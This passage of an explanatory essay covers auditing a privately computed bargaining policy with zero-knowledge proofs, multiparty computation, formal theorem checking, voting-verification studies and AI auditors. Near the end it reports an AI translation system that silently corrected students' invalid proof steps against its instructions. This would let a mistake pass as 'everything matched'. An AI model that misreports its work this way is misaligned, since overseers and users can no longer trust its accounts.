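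*Certificate Validation in Secure Computation and Its Use in Verifiable Linear Programming* (de Hoogh, Schoenmakers and Veeningen, 2016) combines this method with zero-knowledge proofs. It uses three computers, rented from three different companies, in Ireland, Virginia and Taiwan. The participants post encrypted inputs on a public board and send shares of the same inputs to two of the computers, which confirm that the shares match the encryptions. All three computers then solve the linear program and compute its certificate, still in shares. Finally, the two computers that checked the inputs prove that the hidden certificate is valid for the encrypted inputs.

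A wrong result can't pass the check even if all three computers collude, but the inputs stay private only if no two computers collude and all of them follow the instructions. A cheating operator could therefore learn the parties' utilities but couldn't get them to accept a bad policy.

For one linear program with 48 constraints and 70 variables, computing and proving the result took about 35 minutes, and checking the proof took 3.7 minutes. De Hoogh and colleagues estimated that a method that also keeps inputs private from computers that deviate from the protocol would need at least 13 hours of preparation.

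### Landing slots at a busy airport

In *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem*, Lorünser, Wohner and Krenn (2022) applied the same idea to a problem they had worked on with the aviation industry. When bad weather delays flights, an airport has to reassign its takeoff and landing slots. An existing system lets each airline swap slots among its own flights. Swaps between airlines could save more, but airlines don't want competitors to know which of their flights matter most. They also want evidence that nobody gets unfair priority, and they need new assignments several times an hour.

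Each airline states what every slot would cost each of its flights, and the solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost. Suppose the first slot would cost flight A 2 and flight B 3, and the second slot would cost flight A 5 and flight B 9. The best assignment gives flight A the second slot and flight B the first, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8.

The certificate gives every flight and every slot a number, so that a flight's number plus a slot's number never exceeds the cost of pairing them. Here the flights' numbers can be 2 and 3, and the slots' 0 and 3. Every assignment uses each flight and each slot once, so it costs at least $2 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 8$. These numbers solve the *dual* problem and play the same role as $V$ in the five-step check. The airlines see the final assignment, while the costs and the dual solution stay secret.

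Lorünser and colleagues compared several ways of finding the assignment inside a multiparty computation, using the simplex program of de Hoogh and colleagues as the baseline. They ran the work of all three machines on one small desktop computer, with no network delay. The table gives times in seconds for random costs.

| Flights | Simplex baseline | Hungarian method | Fastest method | Making the proof | Checking the proof |
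|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 62 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 1,920 | 67 | 35 | 18 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 7,333 | 170 | 87 | 37 | 0.40 |
| 100 | – | 412 | 185 | 72 | 0.75 |

For 50 flights, the fastest method was about 55 times as fast as the baseline. The baseline stopped working beyond 70 flights, and it ran out of memory for the certificate with even fewer. For 100 flights, the proof covers 10,000 inequalities, and an airline can check it in less than a second.

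These figures make the complete system look somewhat better than it is. The team extended only the Hungarian method, a classic algorithm for assignment problems, to produce the dual solution. With that method, 100 flights take about eight minutes including the proof, or about 16 minutes with costs typical of a real airport. Network delay is a bigger problem. With a delay of 20 milliseconds between the machines, the fastest method's time for 50 flights rose from 35 seconds to more than 16 minutes. The delay hardly affects the proof itself, because the machines need to communicate only once, at the end.

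To save time, the program also reveals to the machines which steps it takes, and these depend on the costs. The steps could reveal, for example, which slot is cheapest for a certain flight. Lorünser and colleagues suggest secretly shuffling the rows and columns of the cost table first, which takes about six seconds for 100 flights, including undoing the shuffle at the end.

Bargaining over a policy would be harder than the airlines' problem, because the airlines minimize a sum while the Nash rule maximizes a product. The reservoir problem with 100 states and ten actions has 1,000 unknowns, and the simplex baseline took over four minutes on a linear problem with 900. The parties also have to decide who runs the three machines. Two towns could each run one and ask a university to run the third, but if the university colluded with one town, together they could recover the other town's utilities.

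### Larger models and recent systems

Proofs that list every state become unwieldy as models grow. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for a single machine at around 540 million constraints. With two parties and ten actions per state, the five steps would reach that limit at about 250,000 states, not counting the commitments.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for the related problem of proving that a secret piece of software meets a public requirement, such as never waiting forever for a reply. One version lists every state and handles about 4,000 within two hours. The other avoids this listing by describing the software as a set of rules with linear conditions. It then uses Farkas' lemma, the theorem behind Baier and colleagues' certificates, to prove each requirement for all states at once.

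The second version took 25 minutes to make a proof, and three to check it, for a model of a computer requesting a network address with about two million states. A version of the same model with about 3,600 states took just as long, because the time depends on the number of rules. More complicated rules can make proofs impractical even for small models. For a scheduler with five processes and about 1,200 states, the program had to prove 38,427 conditions and ran out of memory.

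A reservoir model could also be written as a set of rules, such as "if the level is above 80, releasing water lowers it by 5". But Berrang and colleagues' method doesn't yet cover probabilities, so it can't handle an MDP. The method also keeps the system secret and publishes the certificate, whereas a bargaining proof would publish the policy and hide the certificate.

Other recent work reduces the computation needed to prove the arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts a basic building block of many proof systems to equations that hold only approximately. The Spain system also allows a small error in each constraint, so a division or a square root takes only one constraint, and comparisons take much less work. DeStefano and colleagues aimed for a proof to take at most a thousand times as much work as the computation itself,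 where earlier systems often took a hundred thousand or a million times as much. They tested Spain on linear programs, among other problems, but did not design it to hide inputs. To use it with secret utilities, the parties would have to add a way to hide them and show that the small errors can't add up to more than $\epsilon$.

### What the policy and the weights reveal

No proof can hide what follows from the answer itself. In the reservoir example, everyone can see that the system plays A with probability 0.6. If both towns know that each cares only about its own water, they know that their utilities are 6 and 4. The Nash rule gives them equal gains here, so $6 - d_1 = 4 - d_2$. The second town knows that its own disagreement utility is 0, so it can work out that the first town's is 2.

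The same happens when three parties share 12 units of water. If the split is public, each party can subtract its own disagreement utility from its share to find the common gain, then subtract that gain from the other shares to find the other parties' disagreement utilities. An outsider learns only the differences between the disagreement utilities. If each party sees only its own share, it can still work out the sum of the other two disagreement utilities.

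A policy reveals much less about the reward functions when they are private and could take any form, because many different submissions would lead to the same policy. Repeated bargaining weakens this protection. If the towns keep the same preferences and negotiate again after each change in the weather, every new policy narrows the set of reward functions they could have submitted.

The weights reveal more. Since $w_i = 1/(v_i - d_i)$, anyone who sees a weight of 1/4 can work out that the party gained 4. Multiplying all the weights by a secret number hides the gains but not their ratios. Publishing the weights would slightly reduce the computation needed for the proof, because multiplying a secret reward by a known weight takes almost none. In the example with 100 states, it would save about 2,000 of the 220,000 constraints, which is too little to justify revealing anyone's gain.

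The table of caps $V$ also has to stay secret. At the exact solution, step 4 holds with equality for every action that the policy uses in a state it can reach, so anyone who knows $V$ can calculate the weighted sum of rewards for those actions. With two parties, the second town can subtract its own part and find the first town's rewards, up to a common factor. Berrang and colleagues warn of the same danger in their method, where a public certificate might be enough to reconstruct the secret system, and leave the design of safer certificates as an open problem.

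### What the parties have to trust

The program that checks a zero-knowledge proof can be short. But while a correct checker never accepts a false certificate when the files are open, a zero-knowledge proof of a false claim may exist that the checker would accept, and the parties must assume that nobody has enough computing power to find it. For most of the systems above, this assumption depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem or related problems, which a large quantum computer could solve.

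Proofs must be impossible to forge when the parties accept the policy, but the utilities must stay secret for longer, because an attacker could copy the public board and wait years for a way to decrypt it. The encrypted inputs of de Hoogh and colleagues carry this risk. *Pedersen commitments*, which they discuss as an alternative, hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but someone who knows a certain secret relation between the system's constants can forge proofs. The parties can prevent this by deriving the constants from a public phrase, so that nobody knows the relation.

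Some proof systems can't avoid such a secret. They need a *setup ceremony*, in which several people jointly create public constants from secret numbers and then delete those numbers. If all of them kept and combined their numbers, they could forge proofs. Lorünser and colleagues, whose faster proofs need a ceremony, point out that a separate group of machines would have to run it, since the proof is supposed to protect against the machines that solve the problem. This is simpler for a small group of bargaining parties, who can all take part in the ceremony themselves. As long as a party deletes its own number, it doesn't have to trust the others.

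Parties can also choose a proof system that needs no setup ceremony. Lorünser and colleagues tested one on 90 flights. Making a proof took over two minutes and checking it took about one minute, compared with 65 seconds and 0.4 seconds for their system with a ceremony. They had not yet combined the ceremony-free system with the multiparty computation. Otti's proofs also need no ceremony, and they take less than a second to check.

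The translation into constraints is harder to judge. Suppose the compiler leaves out the constraint $b(1-b) = 0$ for one binary digit. The operator can then set that "digit" to 85 and the others to 0, and the skewed policy passes. With open files, another party's checker would point to action B. With secret files, only the operator can see the numbers, so every party accepts the proof and has no line to dispute. Few parties could find the missing constraint by reading a list of 220,000 constraints.

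But the constraints themselves contain no secrets, so the parties can publish them and test them on made-up utilities with deliberately false certificates before the negotiation begins. They can also have the translation proved correct, meaning that any numbers that satisfy the constraints also pass the five steps. Because the constraints repeat a few patterns for every state and action, one proof could cover models of every size. Angel and colleagues acknowledged that Otti lacked such a proof and called for one, citing an earlier certified compiler as a first effort.

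Alternatively, each party can write its own translation and ask the operator for a separate proof based on it. Each extra proof should take only seconds or minutes, and a missing constraint in one translation would no longer be enough to deceive everyone. The parties still have to inspect each other's translations, because a party could use its translation to learn about another's secret utilities. For example, the second town could add a constraint that the first town's disagreement utility is below 3. If the operator then produced a proof, the second town would know that this utility was below 3.

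## How much skill the audit demands

Few town councils employ anyone who can read a formal proof or inspect 220,000 constraints. Much of the audit doesn't require these skills, and a town can hire someone to do most of the rest. But a hired expert can't supply what only the town knows, such as what its own well is worth.

### Auditing the reservoir policy

Suppose the files are open and the first town wants to audit the policy that plays A with probability 0.6.

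The town starts with its own submission. The official who manages the well finds rewards of 5 and 0 in the file and a disagreement utility of 2. Reservoir water every day is worth 10 to the town, so a disagreement utility of 2 means that the well is worth as much as reservoir water one day in five. Someone who knows the well can judge whether that is right without any mathematics. The same comparison exposes a mistake with units. If the operator had doubled the rewards but left the disagreement utility at 2, the well would appear to be worth reservoir water only one day in ten.

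Next, a clerk downloads the checker, confirms its hash and runs it. People can misread the result. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who thought Lean had confirmed his solution to a major mathematical problem, because most of the proof worked and only a few red marks remained. The red marks were errors, so Lean had not confirmed the solution. A checker for the towns should print only "accept" or "reject".

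Checking a formal proof with a second program takes more know-how. Chow (2025), in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, asked other Lean users whether Lean could export a proof for separate software to check, and whether there were step-by-step instructions. Chow also worried that both programs might use the same version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Two towns' checkers could easily share that library, since both need exact fractions.

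A programmer can read the checker's code and confirm, for example, that its loop tests action B as well as action A. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, prefers this way of gaining confidence in a checker if the program is short. He recalls J Moore's remark that an early theorem prover, NQTHM, was for a time longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the program.

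If the checker comes with a correctness proof, a specialist who knows the proof assistant also has to read the theorem with the parties' agreement at hand.

Checking the world model and the bargaining rule takes other kinds of knowledge. A waterworks engineer would immediately reject a discount factor of 1/2, which values a liter today as much as two liters tomorrow. The bargaining rule is a political matter. The Nash solution gives both towns the same gain over having no deal, so the town that already has a well gets more of the reservoir's water. The second town's council may find that unfair, and no auditor can settle the question for it.

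| Task | Question in the reservoir example | Who can answer it | Can one person answer for all parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a submission | Is our well worth reservoir water one day in five? | an official who knows the well | no |
| Run the checker | Does it print "accept"? | a clerk with instructions | yes |
| Read the code | Does the loop test both actions? | a programmer | yes |
| Read the theorem | Does it cover policies that mix A and B? | a proof specialist who has the agreement | yes |
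| Judge the world model | Does water tomorrow count half as much as water today? | engineers and hydrologists | only if the parties trust the same experts |
| Judge the rule | Should a town with a well get more water? | each council | no |

### Checking a proof without understanding it

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, are optimistic about the specialist's role. They study rules, such as those of some auctions, under which nobody gains by lying. Proving that a rule has this property can be a research result, and people who don't believe the proof may lie anyway. Barthe and colleagues cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, where the school systems had correctly advised parents to rank schools in their true order of preference. Few parents trusted the advice, and they commonly followed strategies based on mistaken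 ideas of how the system worked.

The proposed remedy is for the rule's designer, who has the knowledge and resources, to construct a formal proof that each participant can check by running a program, without having to understand the proof. Barthe and colleagues constructed such a proof for a complicated rule that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into one that rewards honest reporting. Software produced most of the proof automatically, and they completed the hardest steps by hand in two proof assistants.

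This division of labor would suit the towns. The operator could supply the proof that the checker is sound, and each town could confirm it by machine. (The Nash rule doesn't reward honesty, so the theorem would have to be about the checker and not about the towns' incentives.)

It is less clear that such a proof would have persuaded the parents in Denver. They already had assurances from experts and would have needed experts again to tell them what the proof established. A mathematical guarantee also doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents as subjects. It compares Deferred Acceptance, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, with two rules that people can manipulate. Participants misreported often under all three, and the rates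 did not differ significantly.

### What the theorem says

Barthe and colleagues' view leaves out a task that a machine can't take over. Pollack notes that a machine can check whether a file contains a valid formal proof, but a person has to judge whether the theorem means what its author claims, because the claim is in ordinary language.

According to Pollack, the reader needs to read only the theorem, any unproved assumptions and every definition the theorem depends on, not the whole proof. The reader also has to know how the formulas on the screen correspond to what the program stores. Pollack was partly answering a 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who held that people could only believe a machine-checked proof blindly, because it never gets the discussion that ordinary proofs do. He replied that independent checking makes that discussion possible.

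Nearly two decades later, Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, found that the first three formal proofs of major theorems had received hardly any independent scrutiny. He proposed that a skeptical outside expert audit such proofs without giving weight to the team's reputation.

His main example is Flyspeck, a formal proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. It took about 20 person-years and runs to half a million lines. The theorem that combines its parts assumes two results that the team established elsewhere, one with a program generated in Isabelle and the other in about 600 separate sessions of the proof assistant HOL Light. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to confirm that its assumptions match those results. *How to review formalized mathematics* (Mathematics and Computation, 2013) describes a referee doing the same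 kind of work. The machine guaranteed the proofs, but the referee still had to look for wrong definitions, hidden assumptions and unfinished proofs.

A wrong statement can look very much like the right one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Another has only the conclusion that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Current software for translating mathematics into Lean accepts both versions.

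Similar mistakes could spoil a bargaining theorem. For example, the

statement "for every alternative, some policy has a product of gains at least as large" sounds like the Nash condition but holds whatever the operator publishes, because it doesn't mention the published policy.

Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the reservoir has another action, D, which sends the first town its water through a turbine that also powers the second town, with daily rewards of 5 for the first town and 1 for the second. Always playing D yields 10 and 2, while always playing A yields 10 and 0, so always playing A is not Pareto-optimal. Now suppose the theorem rules out only alternatives that make *every* party better off. Always playing A meets this condition, because no policy gives the first town more than 10. A checker that allows a weight of 0 for the second town would accept it, and one could still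 prove the weaker theorem about that checker.

Experts make such mistakes even when they are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) describes a ten-month project to write the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without their proofs. The team included experienced Lean users and reviewed every statement by hand. An audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it.

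Larger collections have the same problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean and counts 291 corrections of statements that didn't match their intended meaning. In about half of these, the Lean version misrepresented an accurate source. By October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues, the count had reached 511. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a widely used test set that were unprovable as written because of slips such as missing brackets. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, also had to revise its specification extensively to match the intended behavior.

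Research theorems are much harder to state than the one about the five steps. Parties could also reuse one bargaining theorem for years, so many people could review it. But an operator might have a reason to mislead people, unlike the mathematicians.

A town that can't read Lean can still help test the definitions. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to prove small facts with known answers about each new definition, and over a third of the collection consists of such tests and other basic facts about definitions. The towns could ask for a proof that the formal definition of the Nash solution admits the policy with probability 0.6 and excludes the one with 0.8. They could also ask for a proof that always playing A is not Pareto-optimal when D is available. Nobody could prove this under the weaker definition, so the request would reveal the mistake. Thinking up such tests takes familiarity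 with the agreement and some arithmetic.

### What people do with a check

Confirming one's own record is the easiest task, and the one with the most evidence about how ordinary people perform. In some settings they do it well. Hakimov and Raghavan (2023), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two doubts a student may have. The district may have computed the assignment wrongly, or it may not have used the promised procedure. They propose settling the first doubt by either publishing each school's cutoff or having students apply in stages and learn from each response. The district has to do both to settle the second.

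*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* tests these ideas in a laboratory, using Deferred Acceptance. According to Hakimov's summary of the work, the experiment compared different ways of running this rule and measured whether students could use the feedback to verify their own match. The published paper reports strong support for both kinds of feedback. Experiments like this usually rely on students, but that may not matter much, since Freer and colleagues found that parents and students misreport at similar rates.

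The check is simple. If three schools have cutoffs of 80, 70 and 60, a student who scored 75 and ranked them in that order should be at the second. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) warns that complex rules are likely to confuse students. When schools reserve seats for certain groups, for example, students have to verify both their school and the type of seat they received. The question about the well is about as simple as comparing a score with a cutoff, but the five steps are harder, and a town can't expect its residents to work through them.

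Elections are less encouraging, because voters have to decide for themselves whether to check. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018) reports on the use of vVote in the 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia. The system took 1,121 votes, 973 of them in London. Each voter got a printed receipt to look up later on the public board. About 40% of the voters surveyed in London said they were likely to do so. There were around 150 lookups, equal to 13.4% of the votes.

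Many voters did not understand what the checks were for. More than half wrongly thought that someone who saw their receipt could learn how they had voted. The survey found no sign that voters who distrusted electronic voting were more likely to use the checks, although the design depends on such voters doing so. The officials also did not tell voters about one check, in which a voter can have a printed candidate list tested before using another one to vote. They thought it was too subtle to explain on the spot.

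People can look at a record and still miss an error in it. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in mock polling places at two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants made their choices on a touch screen, and the machine printed a paper ballot with one race changed. Without prompting, 40% of participants reviewed the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

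Researchers disagree about whether people can't find such errors or don't try. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports that most voters can verify their ballots but most don't. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes less favorable evidence from DeMillo, Kadel and Marks. In a real polling place, half the voters never inspected the printout, and the others looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, although it listed 18 contests. When the researchers showed voters a blank copy of the ballot right afterward, most failed to notice wrong or missing contests.

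Simple changes in procedure helped a lot. When poll workers in Ann Arbor asked people to review the printout, 14% on average detected the error. When participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for and kept to it, 73% reported the problem. A town can copy this by recording its intended numbers in the council's minutes before anyone enters them in the software. The official can then compare two documents instead of relying on memory.

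### What sampling buys

Rausch and colleagues' reasoning about their own voting system also applies to Victoria. If the owner of each altered record independently checks it and reports the change with probability $q$, then $k$ alterations all go unnoticed with probability $(1-q)^k$. In Prahran, the closest race, the winner led by 41 votes, and a cheat would have to move at least 21 votes from one candidate to the other to reverse a result like that. With $q = 0.134$, the chance that nobody notices is $0.866^{21} \approx 0.049$, so at least one voter catches the fraud about 95% of the time.

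That figure is probably too high, because Burton and colleagues counted lookups, and a voter who looks at a receipt may overlook a change. If the reporting rate were the 6.6% from Ann Arbor, the chance of catching 21 alterations would drop to 76%. The example is also somewhat artificial, because the 1,121 electronic votes covered 88 districts, about 13 each on average, so Prahran may not have had 21 to alter.

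| Chance that an owner checks and reports | 1 altered record | 3 altered records | 21 altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (Ann Arbor, no prompting) | 7% caught | 19% caught | 76% caught |
| 13.4% (receipt lookups in Victoria) | 13% caught | 35% caught | 95% caught |
| 73% (Ann Arbor, prompted and with a list) | 73% caught | 98% caught | over 99.9% caught |

For two towns, changing one entry is enough to shift the reservoir outcome. Even a 73% detection rate would miss more than a quarter of such frauds, so each town has to check its own submission every time.

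One complaint from a town is enough to expose a wrong number on the board, because the town can show its own signed file. Voters' complaints are easier to dismiss. Bernhard and colleagues consider a contest with a margin of 1% and polling places of 1,000 voters each. If voters correct 20% of the misprinted ballots, a fraud just large enough to change the result produces an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place, which officials could easily attribute to voters' mistakes.

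Sampling is more useful within a party's own submission. Suppose 5% of a town's 1,000 rewards are wrong because the software mixed up two months. An official who reviews 60 randomly chosen entries has at most a $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%, chance of missing all the wrong ones. But if only one entry is wrong, the same review has just a 6% chance of finding it. So the official should also review the entries that matter most, such as those for a drought.

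### Hiring an auditor

The universal checks, which anyone can make from published data, need only one competent person for the whole group. School admissions show how much an auditor with access to the files can find. According to a report on the 2016–17 school year that Grigoryan and Möller quote, the inspector general's office of Chicago's Board of Education audited more than 18,200 elementary-grade admissions, and nearly 6,900 (about 38%) failed.

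Some of these failures may have come from poor documentation rather than wrong admissions. The auditors interviewed the principals of 30 schools, which together had more than 500 failures. Many principals didn't know all the admission rules, which were scattered across several places. Others knew the rules and broke them, including one who improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew. Parents who saw only their own child's result would have had little chance of uncovering this pattern.

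The auditors had no certificate, so they had to compare individual admissions with the rules. In a bargain, the checker does the comparison, and the auditor can spend the time on the theorem and the world model. The admissions rules were scattered, which could cause problems in a bargain too. If the agreement consists of a treaty, two annexes and a series of emails, even an honest auditor may test the policy against the wrong version of it.

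Who chooses the auditor also matters. In Boston, the school administration's own audit missed an error that a tutor found. Each town should be able to appoint its own auditor, and the agreement should give all the auditors the same files at the same time. It should also let an auditor publish a rejection without the operator's consent, so that the parties find out if a certificate is false.

This arrangement is harder if the towns keep their utilities secret. They could let an auditor see both submissions under a duty of confidentiality, but if the auditor rejects the certificate, the line that fails may contain one town's rewards. The other town would then have to take the auditor's word that it fails, unless the town whose rewards they are agreed to reveal them or the auditor could prove the failure in zero knowledge.

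### AI assistants as auditors

A small town may not be able to afford a proof specialist, but it can ask an AI system to compare the theorem with the agreement. The audit by Browning and colleagues is good evidence that this can work. They ran models from two companies on each file, and the models found errors in statements that experts had written and reviewed. They told the models to look for subtle departures from the paper and suggested testing special cases. They also suggested looking for an easy proof or disproof of the theorem, since either would suggest that the statement was wrong. People then reviewed every finding. Nobody has found further errors since the dataset's release.

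AI systems are less dependable when they translate a text themselves. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and tells them which steps hold. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (nearly 19%). Often the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The step as written was invalid in Lean, so the system corrected it without saying so, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

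If the operator's description of the model contained a mistake, an assistant with this habit might correct it during translation and then report that everything matched, so the audit would miss the mistake the town needed it to catch. In a much smaller test, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined seven AI translations that had passed Lean's checks and found three of them unfaithful. One contained a placeholder where the central definition should have been.

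Asking several assistants helps less if they make the same mistakes. *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only for a first pass on its translations of textbooks and papers, because they can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statement. A human expert has to approve each statement. A town should at least avoid an assistant that the operator supplies, and two towns should choose assistants from different developers.

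The towns can rely on an AI auditor more safely if they ask it for evidence instead of an opinion. They could give it the theorem and the agreement and ask for a policy that satisfies one but violates the other. For the weak theorem above, a good answer would be "always play A". An official can confirm with a few sums that D gives the second town 2 more and leaves the first town no worse off, without trusting the auditor or knowing how it found the example. Similarly, when provers run on *Formal Conjectures*, an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often reveals a faulty statement. If the auditor finds no such policy, the towns learn much less, because it may not have looked hard enough.

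### Does delegation only move the trust?

A skeptic can object that this replaces trust in the optimizer with trust in auditors. The first town can't judge a proof specialist's work any better than it can judge the optimizer's, and the specialist could be careless or take a bribe from the operator.

The objection is right if the towns rely on a single auditor's approval. It is much weaker if several auditors work separately and any of them can block the policy by showing what is wrong with it. The towns then need only one auditor who is both honest and competent, and they don't have to know which one it is. Suppose there are three auditors, and each independently has a 70% chance of being honest and competent. The chance that none of them is both is $0.3^3$, or about 3%. If the towns followed the majority instead, they would need at least two such auditors, and the chance of having fewer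 is about 22%.

This works because the towns can check a rejection without trusting the person who makes it. An auditor who rejects the certificate has to name the line that fails, and anyone can recompute it. One who rejects the theorem has to produce a policy that satisfies the theorem and breaks the agreement. A corrupt auditor who objects without grounds can delay the policy for a few days but can't defeat it. But the auditors have to be independent. Three firms that consult the same AI model, or that all hope for future work from the operator, may provide little more assurance than one.

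This reply is weaker for the world model. If one hydrologist expects a drought every ten years and another every twenty, neither can point to a failed line, and a town that doesn't know the subject has to decide whom to believe. The towns can compare both experts' forecasts with the rainfall that follows, but droughts are so rare that it could take decades to find out who was right. They can also run the optimizer under both assumptions. If the two policies give each town nearly the same utility, the disagreement matters little; otherwise, the towns have to bargain over the assumption as well.
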